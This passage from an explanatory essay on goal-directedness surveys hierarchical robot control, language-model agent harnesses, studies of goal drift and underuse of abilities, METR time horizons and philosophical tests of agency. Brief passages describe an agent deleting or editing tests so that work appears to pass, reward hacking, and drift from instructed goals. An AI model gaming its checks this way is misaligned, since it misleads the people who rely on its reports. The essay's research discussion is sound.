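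The action model also has to respond to the planner's words. When Hu and colleagues trained one on a single instruction, it became less responsive to others, and the whole system's success rate fell from 73% to 32%. By contrast, in *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) started with 38,000 ordinary task labels and used other AI models to produce nearly 2 million more varied commands for the same recordings. Their action model can follow "put the carrot in the pot", but also "open gripper" or an instruction to grasp whatever is at a particular point in the image. If it doesn't recognize the name of an unusual vegetable, the planner can give the vegetable's location in the image instead. In tests on real robots, their system outperformed earlier hierarchical systems.

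### Salt and memory

A planner can also go wrong because the camera doesn't show what the robot has already done. Cai and colleagues had a robot cook eggs with tomatoes, which takes 22 steps and about ten minutes. Adding salt hardly changes how the food looks, and action models given the whole task as one instruction tended to add it repeatedly or not at all. The hierarchical version avoided this by keeping a record of its progress, much as PRS kept track of a valve it still had to hand over.

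Their planner can also propose several possible steps and compare them when its confidence is low. A world model generates a picture of how the scene should look after each step, and another model scores the results. The planner keeps the best candidates, looks further ahead from their predicted pictures, and then chooses an instruction for the action model. This resembles MuZero's search, except that each move is a sentence and can take many seconds to carry out.

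When making milk tea, the robot succeeded completely in 7 of 10 trials with the search and 5 of 10 without it, which is too few trials to be sure that the search helped. The failures without the search happened while the robot was attaching the lid or inserting the straw. These seem to be failures of the lower layer, so it isn't obvious why better planning would have helped.

### The robots of 2026

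DeepMind kept the two-part design in its next models. Gemini Robotics 2, announced in July by Parada (2026) in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, controls a humanoid's legs as well as its arms and hands. The robot Apollo 2 can walk to a table, pick up a watering can and carry it to a bin on a low shelf. The new orchestrator, Gemini Robotics ER 2, directs tasks that last several minutes and can coordinate more than one robot. Parada reports that it is much better at detecting when a step begins and ends, but gives no success rates. A new benchmark measures whether the orchestrator can predict that a task is impossible and ask a person for help, which matters because an agent should drop hopeless plans. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, drawing on DeepMind's own figures, still calls the robots slow and clumsy at the most intricate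 tasks.

Gemini Robotics 2.5 followed in November. According to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*, which relays a report by Ars Technica, its success rate in laboratory tests was 30–100% higher than the previous version's, and it finished tasks 20–30% faster. Apollo 2 robots assembled car components at several Mercedes-Benz factories with a 96% success rate. DeepMind's head of robotics says developers must choose between the highest accuracy in particular situations and the ability to do many kinds of task. The action model that learned only one instruction is an extreme case of that choice.

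Version 2.5 runs on cloud servers, which delays its commands. A short delay does little harm when a robot is choosing which object to pack, but a humanoid could fall over if it waited for a distant server before every balance correction. *CLIFT* (2026) describes a way to divide the work on another humanoid, the Unitree G1. DeepMind's On-Device action model sets targets for the arms and hands, and a walking speed and direction. A separate controller, trained by reinforcement learning, turns these into commands for every joint and keeps the robot balanced. The action model plans 1.6 seconds of movement at a time and doesn't plan again until the robot has carried it out. It runs open-loop during that interval, so if a bottle slipped at the start, the action model couldn't respond until the end, though the balance controller could still correct the robot's balance throughout.

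Helix 02, from the company Figure, has three layers. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* explains that System 2 handles language and planning, System 1 connects all the sensors to all the joints 200 times a second, and System 0 makes fast corrections 1,000 times a second. Figure trained System 0 on more than 1,000 hours of human movement and says this layer replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code for balance and coordination.

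In a four-minute demonstration, a robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in 61 consecutive actions, about one every four seconds. At the stated rates, System 1 ran 48,000 times during the demonstration and System 0 ran 240,000 times. The robot closed a drawer with its hip and lifted the dishwasher door with its foot when its hands were full. The Decoder notes that Figure gave no error rates or number of attempts, and that the dishes were plastic. The video is therefore evidence that the layers can work together for four minutes, but it doesn't show how often they succeed.

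### Which layer has the goal?

If the user changes the destination from London to Lisbon, the orchestrator's instructions change, but the action model and the balance controller stay the same. The goal of packing for the trip is therefore in the orchestrator's input, as the user's request and a record of what remains to be done. The action model receives only the instruction "pack the rain jacket into the luggage", so if the forecast improves while the robot is reaching into the wardrobe, only the orchestrator can cancel it.

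The action model can follow instructions and still act for a goal, just as a thermostat maintains a temperature that somebody else chose. How it responds when its first attempt fails is a better test of whether it has a goal than whether it follows instructions. When the bottle slipped, the action model switched hands to reach the same outcome instead of finishing the motion with the right hand. PRS gave the same kind of evidence when it tried another means, so the action model seems to have had a goal of its own during that step. However, the bottle example comes from a single run that the developers chose to show.

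Other runs suggest that the instruction doesn't always determine the goal. Cai and colleagues gave action models different instructions for the same arrangement of objects on a make-up table, so a model couldn't work out the task from the picture alone. One model generally used the arm that the instruction specified, but tended to pick up a nearby object instead of the named one. If the named object was usually the nearest one in training, "take the nearest object" would have worked almost as well as "take the named object", much as going right worked for the CoinRun agent. A model like this may still recover skilfully after dropping a bottle, even if the instruction was to pick up something else.

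The balance controller has an even narrower goal. It tracks a walking speed and keeps the robot upright, adjusting its commands after a push much as a thermostat responds to an open window. Its goal is the same whether the robot is carrying a rain jacket or a sun hat. Each lower layer can therefore reach its own goal while the robot fails to reach the user's. If the orchestrator looks up the weather for London, Ontario, when the user meant London, England, the action model can pack the wrong clothes neatly while the balance controller keeps the robot upright.

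## Language-model agents: a text predictor placed in a loop

The orchestrator in Gemini Robotics is a language model that can also take in images. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. A program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. These steps don't change the network's weights, so its only information about earlier runs is in the text.

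Such a model can explain how to fix a piece of software, but it can't open the file. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) sets three minimum requirements for an agent: it must measurably affect its environment, pursue goals over several steps, and keep a record of the environment's state between interactions. A model that answers each message separately meets none of them. These requirements are strict, and would also exclude the proportional thermostat, which is purely reactive. An ordinary program around the model, called a harness, supplies the missing parts.

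### The loop

The harness sends text to the model, runs any action that the reply requests, and adds the result to the text for the next call:

```
context = standing instructions + list of tools + task
repeat at most 200 times:
    reply = model(context)
    add reply to context
    if reply contains no tool call:
        return reply
    if the rules allow the call:
        result = run(the call)
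    else:
        result = "not allowed"
    add result to context
    if context is almost full:
        summary = model(context + "summarise the work so far")
        context = standing instructions + list of tools + task + summary
```

A tool is a function that the harness can run, such as one that reads a file or executes a command. The model can only write text, so it requests a tool by writing the tool's name and inputs in a fixed format. This request is called a tool call, and the harness carries it out.

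This pattern goes back to *ReAct* (2022) by Shunyu Yao and colleagues. Researchers had mostly let models either reason in writing or choose actions, and *ReAct* made a model alternate between the two. The model wrote a thought, requested an action such as a Wikipedia search, received the result, and wrote another thought. Each thought became part of the text from which the model predicted its next action, though it changed nothing in the outside world. With only one or two worked examples in the prompt, the method outperformed agents trained by imitation or reinforcement learning. Its success rate was 34 percentage points higher in a simulated household and 10 points higher on a simulated shopping site.

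### A missing penny

Suppose a bill-splitting program divides the total by the number of people and rounds down to a whole penny. If three people split £10.00, each pays £3.33, which leaves a penny unpaid. A user asks an agent to fix this.

| Step | Tool call | Result that the harness adds to the context |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for the splitting function | Its location, and a file of existing tests |
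| 2 | Read the function | The code, including the line that rounds down |
| 3 | Add a test: three shares of £10.00 must total £10.00 | File saved |
| 4 | Edit the function: the first person pays all the leftover pennies | File saved |
| 5 | Run all the tests | New test passes. An old one fails: among seven people, shares may differ by at most 1p, but one is £1.48 and the rest are £1.42 |
| 6 | Edit the function: hand out the leftover pennies one per person | File saved |
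| 7 | Run all the tests | All pass |
| 8 | None; the model reports that it has fixed the bug | The loop ends |

The failed test in step 5 changes only the agent's context, adding a few lines of text that make a different edit the likely continuation. If the harness ran the tests but didn't add the result to the context, the agent would be working in an open loop and might well report success while the seven-person bill was still wrong.

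A thermostat's error is a number, and a programmer has already decided how the thermostat responds to it. Here the model has to work out from "£1.48" and "£1.42" what was wrong with its first idea. PRS could also have tried another method after a failure, but only if someone had already written a method for handling leftover pennies.

The tests are also the agent's sensor, and the agent can tamper with them. Deleting the old test would have made the failure disappear as effectively as step 6 did. The lamp beside the thermostat's sensor has a similar effect, because it raises the reading without warming the rest of the room.

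### Memory and stopping

The context window is the largest amount of text the model can take in at once. It holds the agent's working state, including what PRS stores separately as beliefs and intentions. The task, the test results and the model's abandoned ideas are all in one long text.

Long runs fill the context window, and a summary then replaces most of its contents. The summary can lose details the agent needs later. If it omits a code comment warning that other programs depend on a function's name, for example, the agent may rename the function forty steps later. The loop above copies the original task in full, but not what the agent learned along the way. Many agents therefore also keep notes and to-do lists in files, which remain available after the summary, though the agent has to open them.

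In the simplest harness, the run ends when the model replies without a tool call, so the model's output determines whether the task counts as finished. A stricter harness runs the tests at that point and sends any failures back. It also limits the number of steps or the cost, which at least stops an agent that keeps trying the same useless edit. Within those limits, the model mostly determines when to give up on a plan, whereas PRS's programmers set this through explicit commitment rules.

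### What the harness does and what the model does

Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, divides harnesses into six parts. Applied to the missing penny, they are:

| Part | What it does in the example |
|---|---|
| Observation interface | Turns the test program's output into readable text |
| Context manager | Chooses which files, results and summaries the model receives |
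| Control loop | Calls the model again after each result, and ends the run |
| Action interface | Turns a written request into an edit or a command |
| State store | Keeps the files, notes and a log of the run |
| Verification and governance | Checks the result, blocks forbidden commands and undoes bad edits |

The harnesses of 2026, such as those in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, can be large programs. They may run commands in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where mistakes do little damage, and ask a person before doing anything risky. Some send planning, coding and checking to different models. Developers have also begun to use software to search for better harness designs.

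This machinery affects how well an agent performs. Guo and colleagues cite SWE-agent, whose developers substantially raised a model's score at fixing real software bugs by redesigning its tools without changing the model. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, argues that much of coding agents' recent progress probably comes from such tools rather than from larger models.

That may be right about the size of the gains, but the harness in the example contains nothing about pennies and would run the same way if the task were to translate a manual. The model supplied both ideas for the fix and identified why the first one failed. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, distinguishes between executing a policy and generating one. Kubernetes, a system that keeps server software running, compares the current state with the desired one and applies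 corrections that a developer chose in advance. A language-model agent generates its course of action after it receives the goal.

Training has also moved some of the harness's work into the model. Developers let a model attempt whole tasks in a loop like the one above and reward it based on the outcome. Suppose it tries to fix a bug eight times, and each attempt earns a reward of 1 if it passes a hidden set of tests and 0 if it doesn't. If two attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25. One common method compares each attempt with that average, so a success counts as +0.75 and a failure as −0.25, and training makes the tokens of the successful attempts more likely. If the successful attempts reran the tests after every edit and the others didn't, the model becomes more likely to rerun tests, even though that step earned no separate reward. The method is crude because it also reinforces any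 pointless steps in a successful run.

Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the outcome. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where such checks are possible. The learned goal can differ from the intended one, as it did in CoinRun. If the model can edit the tests that determine its reward, it can make them pass without fixing the bug.

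### Do models use the abilities they have?

When an agent fails, it may lack the ability to succeed, or it may have the ability and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and abilities towards a given goal, and measure it as

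goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of abilities − random result)

A score of 1 means the model did as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

In their simplest task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model could measure them as often as it liked, but each reading of a 10 cm block had a typical error of 1 cm. Averaging 25 readings would cut that to 0.2 cm. To find out how well a model *could* measure, the researchers separately asked it to estimate one block's height and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of this size and always stacked the two blocks that seemed tallest.

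With five blocks, a random pair averages 15 cm and the best pair averages 17.5 cm. Suppose the simulated builder averages 17 cm and the model's real towers average 16.5 cm. The model's score is (16.5 − 15) ÷ (17 − 15) = 0.75. The half-centimetre between 17 and 17.5 doesn't count against the model, because it comes from limited ability.

The goal in three harder tasks was to make two towers of nearly equal height. In one, the model was given the heights and only had to name the best arrangement. In another, it also had to build the towers, while 20% of its actions randomly went wrong, and irrelevant Wikipedia passages interrupted the task. The last task added the noisy measurements.

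Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and most fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger job than when it was the whole job. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure again, but went ahead without doing so. Three of its five readings were above 10 cm, so they were certainly wrong.

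The score measures more than skill. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement when that was the whole task, but no better than other models when building was the last stage of a longer task, which lowered its score. The models ranked in roughly the same order across the four tasks, and that order mostly matched how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. The longer text in the larger tasks did not explain the drop in performance. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but it still fell well short of what it could do.

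The method's main weakness is that a low score is hard to interpret. Developers often train models to keep their answers short, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, and a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing brevity effectively. The score measures how far a model pursues the goal in the prompt, but not whether the rest of its behaviour serves another goal or none. The researchers ran their tests in March and April 2025, on models from 2024 and early 2025, and left out reasoning models because these kept inventing the environment's replies. The scores are therefore weak evidence about the agents of 2026, although the method would still work on them.

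### A maze with a useless key

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined tests of behaviour with probes of the network. Their agent, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, received a maze as a grid of text characters and chose one move at a time towards a goal square. It made more mistakes in larger mazes and in mazes with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping start and goal, made no statistically significant difference, so the agent wasn't relying on a habit such as running to the right, as the CoinRun agent did.

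The researchers then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door and left the key, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves went towards the key. The prompt explained what keys and doors did. Arghal and colleagues suspect that training text influenced the agent, because keys usually matter in the games it describes.

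Next they trained probes to read the type of each square from the network's activity. The model writes out its reasoning before each move. Before this reasoning, a probe identified the type of square correctly about 75% of the time. It could usually place the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but walls were much less clear. After the reasoning, accuracy fell to 60%. The next move became easier to read, with a probe's accuracy rising from 41.5% before the reasoning to 66.5% after, where guessing would give 25%. Sequences of five or more moves were easier to read before the reasoning, though even then the probe got all of the first five moves right only 7.3% of the time. The activity seems to shift from representing a rough map and route towards representing the next move.

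The map might also explain some mistakes. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, 58% on average would have been right in the maze the probe read out. This suggests the agent was often heading for the goal with a faulty map. But there are only four possible moves, and often two of them are good, so some of that agreement must be chance. Overall, the real maze predicted the agent's moves slightly better than the probed one.

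The causal evidence is also thin. Editing a few arrows changed the Sokoban player's route, but replacing the language model's activity at a single layer where the probes had worked didn't change its moves. The moves changed only when the researchers replaced activity in all layers at once, either at the text of the maze or just before the answer. One plausible reason is that the maze is still in the context, so the model can read it again and doesn't depend on the copy that the probe found.

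### Choosing the rhyme first

Better causal evidence of planning inside a language model comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), in which Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and the model's second line ended in "rabbit". The researchers found activity that represented "rabbit", and the alternative "habit", before the model had written the first word of the second line. A model that simply picked one word after another might not choose a rhyme until it reached the end of the line.

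When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" activity, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they added activity for "green", it wrote a line ending in "green". The earlier words also changed to lead sensibly to the new ending, so the planned word guided the words before it.

This planning covers only a single line of verse. It shows that a network that predicts one token at a time can still prepare for later ones. A bug fix, however, may take hundreds of tool calls, and over that many steps an agent relies mainly on plans it has written in its context or its files.

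### Losing the goal in a long run

An agent can drift from a written goal even while the goal remains in its context. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Rauno Arike and colleagues gave agents a goal in their standing instructions, then pressured them to pursue competing goals. Every model drifted to some degree. The best performer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a supporting harness, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. Drift correlated with a growing tendency to repeat patterns already in the context as it got longer.

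One would largely expect this of a text predictor. After a hundred actions of one kind, another of the same kind is a likely continuation, and the instruction forbidding it is a single sentence much earlier in the context. A harness can repeat the instruction near the end of the context. This should help if the problem is distance, but may not if the pattern of repeated actions outweighs the instruction.

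A drifting agent still has the record in its context but acts against it. The comment about the function's name, by contrast, was lost because the summary left it out, and a better record would fix that. Anyone who wants to know why an agent abandoned its task should therefore first check what its context contained at that moment.

### How far the agents get

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. It times skilled people on each task to gauge its difficulty, then fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the human completion time. The agent's time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve crosses 50%. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the time horizon isn't how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people do.

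METR gives GPT-5, added to its results in August 2025, a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. By May 2026 the longest horizon was about 16 hours, as Marcus notes, and METR warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything beyond that. Up to then the horizon had doubled about every four months. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added tasks that take people far longer, and more open-ended ones, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). They found that some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report.

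The trend in time horizons is more certain than the exact figures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long humans take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 16-hour horizon could be anywhere between about 7 and 37 hours.

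These results are evidence about how agents pursue goals as well as how skilled they are. METR excludes long tasks that are just a series of short ones. A typical long task is to debug a complex system where each repair exposes a new fault, which makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. To succeed, an agent must keep working toward one outcome through many failures. METR also checks runs for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a good score without doing the task, so tampering with the tests shouldn't count as success. The horizon describes the model and harness together, because METR picks a suitable harness for each model.

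Agents do less well when success is hard to define. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, Newsroom America reports. They did rate recent models' attempts much higher than those of a year earlier. At OpenAI, agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Success rates varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

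### A character with goals?

Some researchers think it is a mistake to credit the model itself with goals. In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds propose that a chatbot plays a character. In their example, a person playing twenty questions thinks of an object and is committed to it. A model that has answered several questions may name one object at the end, but if someone reruns that last reply, it may name a different object that fits the same answers. On this view, the agent that fixed the bill wrote what a conscientious programmer would write next, and the wish to fix it belonged to that character.

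The opposing view is that stable, corrective behaviour is enough, whatever the model was "playing". The agent changed its method when the first edit failed, kept working toward the same outcome, and stopped once the bill added up. If somebody had undone its edit before step 7, the tests would have failed and the agent would probably have repaired the code again.

Which view is right makes little difference to predicting the bug fix, because a character who competently fixes bugs needs to make the same edits as an agent that wants them fixed. The role-play view is more useful when the text changes. It predicts that a long stretch of out-of-character behaviour in the context will pull the agent away from its instructions, which is roughly what the drift experiments found. It also fits the agent's picking up the useless key, since characters in games pick up keys. Observing corrective behaviour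 in one run would not help predict either result.

But the twenty-questions example generalises less than it may seem to. The couplet experiment shows that a model can choose a word before writing it. Once an agent has written its plan into the context, rerunning a later step will usually continue that plan. Training on whole tasks weakens the role-play view further, because it rewards code that works rather than text that sounds like a programmer's.

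The easiest way to locate the agent's goal is to swap parts of the system. If the user's request changes from fixing the rounding to adding a tip, the same model and harness will do a different job. If an engineer replaces the model halfway through with another good one, the agent will probably keep fixing the same bug, because the task and the failed test are still in the context. In this respect the goal is in the text, as Shakey's was in a formula. But the new model would have its own trained tendencies, such as cutting its measurements short or going after keys, which editing the task description doesn't reliably remove.

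## Tests for whether a system acts for a goal

If a language-model agent has a goal, swapping the request or the model shows which parts of the agent that goal depends on. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed more general tests for whether a system has a goal, and these can give opposite results for the same machine. Some tests concern only behaviour, while others require a particular kind of mechanism or history. In *Interrogating artificial agency*, Wong compares the two approaches to those of a field biologist, who can only observe and interact with a new species, and a physiologist, who studies how it works inside.

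### Actions with mental causes

Most philosophers start from what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* calls the standard theory, a causal account in which an action is something a person does intentionally, because of what they want and believe. Suppose you turn on a light because you want to see and believe that the switch works the lamp. Your desire and belief cause your hand to move, and they are also your reasons for moving it. If the light happens to alert a burglar, alerting the burglar is still something you did, though not intentionally.

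The desire and belief have to cause the movement in the right way for it to be intentional. In an example from the philosopher Donald Davidson, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and believes that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement, but he didn't let go intentionally. Philosophers have had great trouble saying what the right way is.

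PRS seems built to fit this theory, since its stored beliefs, goals and intentions cause it to prompt an astronaut to close a valve. But most defenders of the theory require more than labelled data, namely internal states that represent the world and that the agent can reason from. Davidson thought that only creatures with language had such states. That excludes many simple organisms that seem to act, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the theory describes one important kind of agency among several. The theory is also hard to apply to a trained network, because nobody can check whether the network has a desire without first deciding which patterns of numbers would count as one.

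### The intentional stance

In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes a way to predict a system's behaviour that he calls the intentional stance. An observer treats the system as rational, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation, and predicts that it will do whatever serves those desires. An observer can also take the physical stance, which predicts from the laws of physics, or the design stance, which assumes that the system will work as its designer intended. For Dennett, a system really has beliefs and desires if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably and in detail, whatever its internal workings.

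A thermostat easily meets this standard. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, explains that under the stance, the thermostat closed the switch at noon because it perceived that the room was below 65 °F, wanted it to be at 65, and thought that closing the switch would help. Bennett accepts such descriptions only if they meet a "unity condition". An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells, and probably no single chemical mechanism covers all these cases and no others. Describing the animal as wanting food unites them. One simple mechanism already covers everything the thermostat does, so describing it as wanting warmth adds nothing.

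Dennett put the thermostat at the bottom of a scale that rises to people, with no sharp line between the two. The same device could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so little about it ties its states to temperature in particular. If engineers gave it more ways to detect cold and produce heat, fewer other interpretations of its states would fit.

Goals need not exist only in the mind of the observer. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* quotes a passage in which Dennett describes patterns in human affairs that persist through physical disturbances that "might as well be considered random". A Martian who could track every particle on a commuter's route home might predict each movement and still not notice that the commuter would have taken another road home if the usual one had been closed. Observers who ignore the pattern lose predictive power, whatever their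 interests. Someone who thinks that goals are real can accept all this and add that the pattern must have a cause inside the system.

The stance does not specify how good the predictions must be or what an observer should compare them with. Later researchers developed it into experiments and formulas that specify both.

### Changing what the actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A company that sets a price to maximise profit would choose a different one if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to fit a pipe may block the water perfectly, but it wouldn't change shape if the pipe were wider. A test that considers only actual behaviour could mistake the rock for an agent, because an agent trying to stop the water could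 do no better.

Their main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. An experimenter can then change the position of the cheese or the ice:

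| Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of going the chosen way | Success if the mouse chooses right | Success if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

After either change, a mouse that wants the cheese should switch to going left once it has had enough trials to learn about the change, while a mouse with a habit of going right will keep going right.

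The experimenter can also find out whether the mouse wants the cheese or just likes the square on the right. Suppose the experimenter hands out cheese at random, wherever the mouse ends up. A mouse that wants only cheese no longer has any reason to respond to changes in the ice. If it still responds, it must care about where it stands. Kenton and colleagues turn this reasoning into an algorithm and prove that it identifies decisions and goals correctly under strong assumptions, such as that every agent always chooses the best policy available to it. When a person and a robot share a single goal, the algorithm counts them as one agent.

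For the thermostat, Kenton and colleagues imagine a heater that cools the room. Suppose an installer reverses the effect of the heated room's proportional controller in this way. It is 5 °C outdoors and the room starts at 20 °C. The room falls to 18.5 °C after one step, about 16.6 °C after two and 14 °C after three, because the unit cools harder as the room gets colder. The controller's rule doesn't change in response, so by this test the installed thermostat is not an agent.

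The thermostat's designers, however, would have reversed its rule if they had known how the heater worked. The larger system, made up of the thermostat and the process that created it, therefore does adapt, and Kenton and colleagues count it as an agent. In reinforcement learning, they likewise count the training process as an agent, but usually not the finished policy. If someone swapped the effects of a game's left and right buttons, a trained and frozen network would generally keep pressing the same buttons, but more training would produce a different policy. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

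Including the designers makes the test very easy to pass, since people would have made almost any useful object differently if the world had been different. A toaster would pass, although it runs in an open loop. But the wider test can reveal influences that a narrower one would miss. Other researchers had proposed a recommendation system that would have no incentive to shift users' opinions, because its reward came from a model's predictions of clicks instead of actual clicks. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers usually fit such a model to past clicks. If people's opinions responded differently to what they saw, the click data would change, which would change the model and then the policy. The system would therefore adapt to how it influences people, which its designers wanted to prevent.

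### Measuring goal-directedness in bits

The Kenton test gives only yes or no answers. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a graded measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which makes the intentional stance precise. A system is goal-directed towards an outcome to the extent that we can predict its actions better than chance by assuming it pursues that outcome.

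To calculate it, one first needs to know what a system with the goal would do. It might be more or less competent, so MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of success it could achieve. For each level they use the most random policy that achieves it, which avoids assuming anything else about the system. For a single decision, this policy gives each action a probability proportional to

e^(β × *U*)

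where *U* is the action's expected utility (how well it serves the goal) and β measures competence. If β is 0 the choices are random, and as β grows the model picks the best action more and more reliably. The score is

MEG = max E[ Σ ( log₂ *P* − log₂ (1 ÷ *k*) ) ]

Here *P* is the probability the model gives to the action the system took, and *k* is the number of available actions, so random guessing gives each action a probability of 1 ÷ *k*. The sum runs over all decisions, E is the average over the system's actual behaviour, and "max" means choosing the β that gives the best predictions.

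Suppose that a mouse can go left or right and can smell which side the cheese is on. If it always goes to the cheese, the best model gives that action a probability of 1, against 0.5 for a guess. The score is log₂ 1 − log₂ 0.5 = 1 bit. If it goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the best model predicts exactly that, and the score is

0.8 × log₂(0.8 ÷ 0.5) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2 ÷ 0.5) = 0.54 − 0.26 = 0.28 bits

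The score falls a long way because an 80% mouse is much harder to predict. A more confident model would do worse: one that expected the mouse to succeed 95% of the time would score only 0.08, since the formula penalises confident mistakes heavily. A mouse that ignores the smell scores 0. (MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, so their figures for the same two cases are 0.69 and 0.19.)

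A mouse that *avoids* the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.28, because β can be negative. The score indicates that the mouse's success or failure is unlikely to be an accident, and one can add a minus sign to mark avoidance. MacDermott and colleagues prove that doubling every utility leaves the score unchanged, and that a system scores 0 for any outcome it can't affect. The maximum score grows with the number of decisions, reaching 10 bits for ten choices between two actions, so scores from tasks of different sizes aren't directly comparable.

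If the goal is unknown, a tester can calculate the score for many possible goals and take the highest. MacDermott and colleagues did this in a small simulated world where an agent had to reach a corner without being blown off a cliff. When they enlarged the target area, the score for the official goal fell, because reaching a large target is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it. The best-fitting goal still scored highly, because the agent always went to the nearest part of the target, as if only that part counted.

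In the heated room, a test's result depends heavily on which goals and conditions the experimenter includes. Suppose mild and cold days are equally common and the heater has two steady outputs, 1.5 and 2.5 degrees per step. To hold the room at 20 °C, the heater must use the lower output on mild days and the higher one on cold days.

| System | Days tested | Goal considered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
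| Integral controller, once it has settled | Mild and cold | 20 °C | 1 bit |
| Heater fixed at 1.5 | Mild only | 20 °C | 1 bit |
| Heater fixed at 1.5 | Mild and cold | 20 °C | 0 bits |
| Heater fixed at 1.5 | Mild and cold | As cool as possible | 1 bit |

Testing on cold days shows that the fixed heater isn't aiming for 20 °C, but an experimenter who considers every possible goal will still find one that fits its behavior perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score applies only to the test conditions, and that any system with a fixed rule scores the maximum if "producing exactly these actions" counts as a possible goal. They therefore recommend describing goals in terms of outcomes, though this isn't enough for the fixed heater. They also suggest changing the conditions to separate true goals from ones that merely fit. Calculating the score requires the ability to run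 other policies in the same environment, and may take too much computation for large systems.

### Does the answer depend on the observer?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that no test can avoid depending on choices made by the observer. They start from a common definition with four conditions: an agent is separate from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to pursue that goal. Each condition, they argue, holds only relative to one of the observer's choices, which together they call a reference frame.

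| Condition | What the observer has to choose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Separate from its surroundings | Where the system ends | A stick in someone's hand could be part of the person or part of the environment |
| Source of its actions | Which causes to include | A wall falls over, but the energy came from a wrecking ball |
| Has a goal | Which goals are meaningful | A rock could have the goal of rolling downhill, or of convincing everyone that it is a rock |
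| Adapts | Which changes count | A fixed rule gives different actions for different inputs, but always the same action for the same input |

In practice, where one draws the boundary of a system can change which agents one finds, for example in systems like Dreamer that train an actor and a critic. Kenton and colleagues show that if one analyzes the parts separately, there are two agents, a critic that aims to be accurate and an actor that aims to get high ratings from the critic. The actor doesn't respond directly to changes in how its actions affect the world. If one treats the two networks as a single system, they form one agent that pursues reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both descriptions.

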